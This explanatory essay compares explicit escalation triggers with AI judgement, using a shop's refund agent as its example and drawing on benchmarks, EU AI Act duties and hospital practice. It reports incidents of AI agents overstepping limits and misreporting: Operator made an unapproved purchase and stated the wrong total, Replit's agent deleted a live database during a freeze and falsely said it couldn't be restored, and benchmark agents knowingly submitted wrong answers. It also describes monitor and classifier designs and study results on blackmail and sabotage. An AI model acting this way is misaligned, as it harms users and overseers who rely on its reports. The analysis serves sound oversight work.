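| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0 | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 0 | 25% |

DeepSeek's stated policy was to always refuse requests involving religious proselytising, but its behaviour matched this policy on none of the test requests. The most consistent model, o4-mini, was also the only one that gave no testable policy for some categories.

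These scores depend heavily on rewording. The main test had 450 harmful requests and 9,000 reworded versions of them. DeepSeek refused 66% of the originals but only 14% of the reworded versions, and GPT-4.1 refused 67% and 23%. A policy of refusing every request of a certain kind should cover the reworded ones too, so the mismatch between stated policy and behaviour is real, but the models followed their policies much better when requests were plainly worded. The scoring may also have exaggerated the problem, since a long reply with no refusal phrase counted as compliance even if the model had misunderstood the request. DeepSeek also sorted the policies and judged the unclear replies, although it was one of the models tested and Mittal describes the judge as external to them.

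The study also doesn't closely match the shop's problem. It tested refusal rather than escalation, and none of the models is newer than 2025. The models described a general policy in advance, whereas the reviewer wants an explanation of one past decision. Such an explanation seems harder to check, because a general policy can be tested on new cases.

The agent's explanation can still be useful as a lead. If it mentions the customer's good history, the reviewer can check whether the agent opened the customer's file. But she should rely on the log for what happened, and treat any explanation the log doesn't support as a guess.

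### A purchase by OpenAI's Operator

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) gives his account. He had logged in to his grocery accounts so that Operator could search them, which also gave it access to his saved credit cards. A few minutes after he walked away from his computer, his phone alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought eggs on Instacart, a grocery delivery service, for $13.19, or $31.43 with delivery, fees and a tip.

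OpenAI had published the applicable rule two weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the agent should ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order. Deciding what is "significant" takes judgement, but the example covers this case. The agent's instructions were more explicit. They required confirmation "before the final step of any task with external side effects" and listed submitting purchases as an example, according to a passage that the researcher Johann Rehberger extracted and Willison (2025) published in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*.

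The condition clearly held, and the evidence came from Fowler's card company rather than the agent. Operator reported the purchase afterwards but never asked for permission, so it broke the rule. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards. The rule required confirmation even for a purchase the user had requested, so it doesn't matter whether "find" could mean "buy".

Operator also reported the wrong total, $19.68. Fowler thought Instacart's checkout screen had probably hidden some of the fees. A reviewer who relied on Operator's report would have known about the purchase but understated its cost by more than a third.

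The rule was a good one, since a single question would have prevented the purchase, but OpenAI relied on the model to ask it. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that in a test on 607 tasks from 20 categories of risky action, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. The rate for purchases may have been higher or lower than this average, but OpenAI knew before launch that the model would sometimes fail to ask. After the incident, the company promised stricter confirmation requirements. It has since folded Operator into ChatGPT, so the 92% figure is for an old model.

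### Replit's deletion of a production database

The second incident is harder to review because the exact rule is uncertain. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted the application's live database. The database contained records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*.

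Lemkin had put the project under a freeze. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* gives the instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", but takes this wording from the agent's messages after the deletion. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports another instruction, to show all proposed changes before making them, which it takes from Lemkin's screenshots of the agent's replies. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

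The best-known detail is that Lemkin warned the agent eleven times, but it is unclear what the warnings were about. SaaStr describes eleven warnings in capital letters against changing code during the freeze. In The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin's remark about telling the agent eleven times follows a complaint about a database full of invented people.

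The main finding doesn't depend on the exact wording. Lemkin's own account supports the existence of a freeze, and both reported instructions required the agent to involve him before it changed anything. Deleting a database is a change on any reading. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) describes a "code and action freeze", whereas a freeze on "code" alone might have left room for argument about data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Nobody has suggested that Lemkin gave permission. The agent therefore breached the rule by acting when the condition held.

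The agent said it had "panicked" when its database queries came back empty. That may describe what happened just before the deletion, but it is poor evidence of the cause. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried the restore function anyway and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data for good.

The rule requiring permission before a change was sensible, but it existed only in the conversation. SaaStr reports that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze and that the application used one database for both development and live data. Replit responded by separating development data from live data and announcing a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a code freeze. Replit's *Development and production* now describes the agent as reading live data through a read-only copy,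 which protects the live data whether or not the agent follows its instructions.

This review would have been much easier with a short record of the text of the freeze, the time it began, the command the agent ran and any approval from Lemkin.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of this record-keeping compulsory, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides whether people can get a loan. An online shop's refund agent does nothing similar, so it is probably exempt, while a bank's agent that scores loan applicants is probably covered.

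As adopted in 2024, the Act requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime (Article 12). The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For most systems the Act doesn't list the fields to record, but for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. Both the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise (Articles 19 and 26).

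The supplier must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively (Article 14). The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties don't require an escalation rule with explicit triggers, although such a rule could be part of how an organisation complies.

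These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law that took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new dates, given in the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), are 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

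Keeping logs for only the six months the law requires may be too short for a useful review. If a customer complains about a loan that a bank refused eight months ago, and the bank has already deleted its logs, it won't be able to show which rule was in force when it refused the loan.

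## Judgement alongside explicit triggers

Even with a complete log, the shop's owner can only check whether Rule A's triggers worked as written. Suppose a customer writes that her new kettle gave her son an electric shock and asks for her $40 back. She passes the identity check and doesn't ask for a person, so Rule A lets the agent pay her and move on. The owner would want to know at once, since the shop may have two hundred more of those kettles in the warehouse. The owner could add a trigger for electric shocks, but it wouldn't cover other hazards, such as a toy that nearly choked a toddler.

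People who favour judgement argue that no list foresees every situation, and that someone who understands why the rules exist can often work out what to do when none of them applies. Anthropic takes roughly this position in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The company generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, though it keeps a short list of things a model must never do. It also accepts that rules are more predictable and that breaches are easier to spot. Anthropic explains its reasons at length because it thinks this makes training more likely to produce good values.

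OpenAI moved in a similar direction in October 2026, when it reorganised its own guidance, the Model Spec, around five values. It reasoned that more capable models need judgement where instructions run out, but must still stay within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. In an earlier explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that the preamble should help when it is unclear how the text applies to a case. The shop's owner could apply this idea by telling the agent that her limits exist to catch fraud and dangerous products. An agent that understood this purpose would escalate the kettle claim, even though $40 is well below the limit.

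### Whether principles carry over

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether models learn more from reasons than from examples. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. After training on about 10,000 transcripts of a model behaving well in similar dilemmas, it still misbehaved 15% of the time. When the transcripts also tended to include the model's reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set.

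The researchers got the same result from a set of conversations 28 times smaller, in which a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, and the rate was 19% when they left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate automated audit, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the test had improved test scores but not audit results.

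This is good evidence that a principle can apply to cases its authors didn't include. But the test measured whether a model refrained from serious wrongdoing, which is quite different from noticing that a $40 refund should be reviewed. A shop that rents its model also can't retrain it, so it has to rely on instructions.

Other results are less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about AI systems, before the final stages of training, to influence its behaviour. Documents about well-behaved and badly behaved systems led to similar scores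 on realistic chat and agent tests. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, had more success with documents about a model's own specification. Two models that received identical training afterwards could adopt different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed.

Models therefore sometimes apply a principle to new cases, but nobody can yet predict which ones from the principle alone, so the owner has to find out by testing.

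### How well agents judge when to ask

The most direct test of this kind of judgement is HiL-Bench, introduced in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026). Annotators took 300 software and database tasks and removed or muddled 1,131 pieces of information, just under four per task. For example, one database question asked about "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask questions of a colleague simulated by a language model. If a question targeted a gap, the colleague supplied the missing fact; otherwise, it replied that the question was irrelevant. An agent had to fill every gap to complete a task.

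The researchers gave each model three tries at a task and counted it as solved if any try succeeded.

| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, had to ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
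| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The benchmark also scores the questions themselves. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent fills by asking. The combined score is

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent fills four of five gaps but asks 50 questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. The simple average of the two is 44%, but its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. For the shop, low recall means missed escalations and low precision means needless ones.

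On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a precision of 54% and a recall of 61%. GPT-5.3-Codex's questions were about as reasonable, with a precision of 55%, but it seldom asked one when it needed to, so its recall was only 14%.

The drop in solved tasks makes the models' judgement look worse than it was, because an agent that fills three gaps out of four gets no credit. An agent with a 61% chance of filling each of four gaps would fill all four in about 14% of tries. Given three tries, it would succeed at least once about 36% of the time, close to the 39% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved. Few refund claims have four hidden gaps, so a shop's agent should fail less often than these figures suggest.

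The annotators also made the benchmark harder by keeping only gaps that an agent couldn't fill by guessing or searching. Every task had gaps, so the results provide little evidence about how often an agent would interrupt work that needed no questions.

One result supports the argument that nobody can list every trigger in advance. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read only the description of a database task, its recall was 11%, compared with 61% when it could also explore the database. Most of the gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work.

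But agents didn't always ask about the problems they noticed. The researchers had a model classify the agents' failures on database tasks. In 20 of Claude's failures, the agent had pursued the wrong goal, made something up or knowingly handed in bad work. In eight of those, it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong, although it could have asked for help. Under Rule B, these eight would be rare cases in which a reviewer could say with some confidence that the agent was unsure and should have escalated.

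### Training an agent to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it gained up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found. The researchers trained the model on 120 tasks of one kind and then tested it on 30 new ones. Precision, recall and the share of solved tasks all improved. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and the reverse was also true.

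The points contain a threshold of their own. If a question has a probability p of targeting a gap, asking it gains points on average when

0.3p > 0.1(1 − p)

which means when p is above 25%. The final reward lowers this to about 15% for a task with four gaps, because each gap found is worth another quarter of a point. Someone who wanted fewer interruptions could raise the penalty for irrelevant questions and train the model again.

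The results show that judgement can improve, but 30 test tasks of each kind are too few to show by how much. The training also depended on a list of gaps that people had written and checked. To train an agent for the shop in the same way, somebody would first have to decide which claims the agent should ask about.

The best newer models do much better without this special training. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3%. The scores appear to be the share of tasks solved within three tries. Claude Opus 4.6 had 38.3% on the leaderboard but 24% across both kinds of task in the original paper, so part of the overall rise may come from changes in how Scale Labs runs the test. The top two scores are still more than double Opus 4.6's leaderboard score. However, GPT 5.6 Sol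 scored 32.3%, lower than the older GPT 5.5 at 39.7%.

The instructions and software around a model matter too. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu et al., 2026) tested ready-made coding agents on HiL-Bench tasks, first with their default settings and then with instructions designed to make them ask. The share of tasks solved rose from 7% to 53% for OpenAI's Codex, but only from 3% to 15% for Claude Code.

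The two agents responded to different wording. Telling the agent that it "MUST ask", along with a stricter rule against guessing, raised the average number of questions per run by 4.2 for Codex and by 0.9 for Claude Code. Removing permission to infer answers from existing code helped Claude Code more than those changes did, but it had no effect on Codex because Codex was already asking about as often as it could. A prompt that works well with one agent therefore may not work with another.

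### Refunds that stay under the limit

Anyone who knows an explicit trigger's limit can stay under it, a weakness that judgement may not share. A $600 refund paid as three refunds of $200 never sets off Rule A's original money trigger, because none exceeds $200. A cumulative limit fixes this, and the owner's revised trigger already applies one to each order. That trigger sends the second refund to a person if all three belong to one order, but the agent can still pay all $600 if they belong to three orders. The owner could add a limit of $400 per customer over 30 days, which would escalate the third refund. This would also catch some honest customers who return a lot in one month, and she can replay last month's log to count them.

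Every repair leaves some other way around the rule, which is a good reason not to rely on triggers alone. But each repair lasts, because the owner can add the three $200 refunds to her test cases and confirm that no future version of the rule lets them through.

Someone may also be able to get around an agent's judgement by arguing it out of its doubts. Anthropic designed Claude Code's classifier to read the user's messages and the agent's requested actions but not the agent's explanations. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision. The owner could likewise have a second model read the customer's messages and the proposed refund, but not the agent's opinion of the claim.

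### Triggers that wear out reviewers

The other common objection is that explicit triggers cause too many escalations, and that people who have to approve everything stop paying attention. Claude Code is the best-documented case. Without auto mode, it asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, unless the user has already allowed the action. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of these prompts.

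That figure doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do push back on some requests. Plans may need changes more often than commands do, but they also come up less often and give the user something substantial to read. By June 2026, about half of the users who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands skip the approval prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off.

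The test with planted commands gives clearer evidence. Testers stopped 13.6% of those commands and the classifier stopped 89%. The classifier blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 89.6%, so a tired human reviewer would have added about half a percentage point to the classifier's rate.

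Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because it covers only flagged sessions, a model did the grading, and users chose the mode themselves.

The trouble was that the conditions held for so many routine commands, which an owner can change. None of this shows that they were too explicit. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of mistakes, the earlier formula gives a refund limit of about $1,470 instead of $200. At that catch rate, nearly all of the shop's reviews would cost more than they saved.

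### How auto mode divides the work

Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with the classifier's judgement, but it combines that judgement with fixed rules. Some of these rules always deny an action. For example, the classifier may never approve sending the user's code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. An organisation can also add its own denials. The response to such an action is fixed, but a model still has to recognise the action.

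The fallback to a person, triggered by three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, can be checked more strictly. Before then, Claude receives the reason for each block and looks for a safer approach, so a mistaken block usually leads to one retry. If nobody is available to respond when the fallback happens, the process ends.

These counts also keep the number of interruptions low. In a sample of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If mistaken blocks were spread evenly, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions to reach twenty of them. An interruption therefore usually means something unusual has happened, so the user has a reason to read it.

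Better triggers would be unlikely to fix some of the classifier's mistakes. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to clean up some proposed code changes doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. People and the classifier can both misjudge how much a vague request allows. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

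### Vital signs and worried nurses

Hospitals have combined numeric limits with staff judgement for decades. Under a typical rapid-response system, ward staff should call an emergency team when a patient's vital signs cross a set limit, such as a heart rate above 140. They may also call if they are seriously worried about a patient, even if every vital sign is normal.

The best-known trial of such a system is the 2005 MERIT study, which covered 23 Australian hospitals. Hospitals that introduced the system made far more emergency calls, but their combined rate of cardiac arrests, unplanned intensive care admissions and unexpected deaths wasn't significantly lower. The trial tested the whole system, so its results can't separate the effect of the numerical criteria from that of staff worry. Staff often failed to call the team for patients who met the criteria. A numerical trigger can't do much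 if a busy person has to act on it, which is one reason for the shop to put its money limit in code.

The evidence on worry is mainly observational. In a 2015 review, Douw and colleagues found that nurses' worry could arise with or without a change in vital signs, which suggests that it can sometimes give an earlier warning. They also identified recurring signs behind it, such as agitation, pain and lack of progress. These findings suggest that each kind of criterion can pick up patients the other would miss, and that some of what experienced staff call worry is specific enough to write down, though they don't establish that acting on worry saves lives.

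### A minimum that judgement can add to

The shop can use the same structure. Its agent must escalate if any explicit trigger holds, and it may also escalate whenever it judges that a person should see the claim. The triggers set a minimum. Judgement may add escalations to that minimum but may never cancel one. If T₁ to Tₙ are the triggers and J is the judgement that a person should look, the combined rule is

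escalate if T₁ or T₂ or … or Tₙ or J

Since "or" joins all the conditions, poor judgement can cause needless escalations but can't prevent the escalation of a claim that meets a trigger. The kettle claim goes to a person because of J, while the $240 coffee machine claim does so whatever J is. Rule A's third trigger is also easier to include, because a model that reads the messages can identify customers whom a "talk to a person" button would miss.

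Claude Code comes close to this arrangement, since its classifier can't overrule a user's "ask" and "deny" rules. Auto mode also sets aside any "allow" rule so broad that nearly every command would skip the classifier. Narrow exemptions, such as permission to run a code formatter, still apply, but the user chose those in advance.

Supporters of judgement will like the ban on cancelling least. An agent may quickly see that the coffee machine claim is good, and it will often be right. In the replay, staff changed only three of the 75 claims between $200 and $350. But if the agent could skip the review whenever it was sure enough, the $240 claim would go to a person on some runs and not on others. The owner could then no longer write "escalation" beside that claim in her answer key, which is the same problem she had with Rule B.

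Anthropic's figures give some idea of the risk of letting a second check cancel a warning. Its classifier has a quick filter that flags anything suspicious, then a slower check that clears the actions it considers harmless. The slower check reduced mistaken blocks from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%, but it also cancelled some correct warnings, which raised the share of real dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. That may be a sensible trade for a coding tool, which few people would use if it blocked one harmless action in twelve. Both stages rely on a model's judgement, so the figures don't show how well an agent would do at overruling a money limit.

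If needless reviews cost the shop too much, the owner can change the trigger, for example by raising the limit for one type of goods. The agent still doesn't decide whether an individual claim needs review.

Escalations based on the agent's judgement should also be worth their cost. Suppose the agent uses its judgement to send staff 20 of the 880 refunds of $200 or less, and they find six of the estimated 18 mistakes, averaging $80 each. The reviews cost $120 and save $480. At $6 a review and $80 a mistake, the extra escalations cover their cost as long as at least 7.5% of them are mistakes. The kettle wouldn't count towards that figure, because the refund was correct and the escalation was useful as a warning, so she should record such cases separately.

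She also has to keep the additions few enough that staff still read them. If the agent starts escalating every slightly blurred photograph, she should tighten the instructions for its judgement and leave the triggers unchanged.

### Testing each part

To test the triggers, the owner can add the three $200 refunds and a click on the button to her existing answer key. Code should give the required answer every time, so a single wrong result means a fault needs fixing. A few of the cases should be large claims that look obviously genuine, to confirm that the agent can't pay them just because it is confident.

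To test the agent's judgement, she needs claims that meet none of the triggers. Some should worry her, like the kettle, and the rest should be ordinary claims that the agent ought to pay. Suppose she labels 50 worrying claims and 950 ordinary ones, and the agent escalates 40 of the worrying claims and 60 of the ordinary ones. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 40%. Whether that is good enough depends on how serious a missed warning would be. She needs enough cases for a useful estimate and has to measure again whenever the model or wording changes.

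She should also set aside some of the worrying claims while she works on the instructions. If she adjusts the wording until the agent handles the kettle and the toy, she can no longer use those two claims to test how it will treat a hazard new to both of them. Trinh and colleagues kept 100 of their 300 tasks private for an unbiased test.

The log should record whether a trigger or the agent's judgement caused each escalation. If no trigger held and the agent paid for the kettle without telling anyone, it judged badly, but an auditor has no breach to report. The owner can improve the instructions or add a trigger for similar cases. For example, she could add a question to the returns form asking whether the product hurt anyone, and require the agent to escalate every "yes". This trigger is checkable because the agent can't change what the customer ticks. The agent would still use its judgement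 when a customer mentions an injury only in their message.
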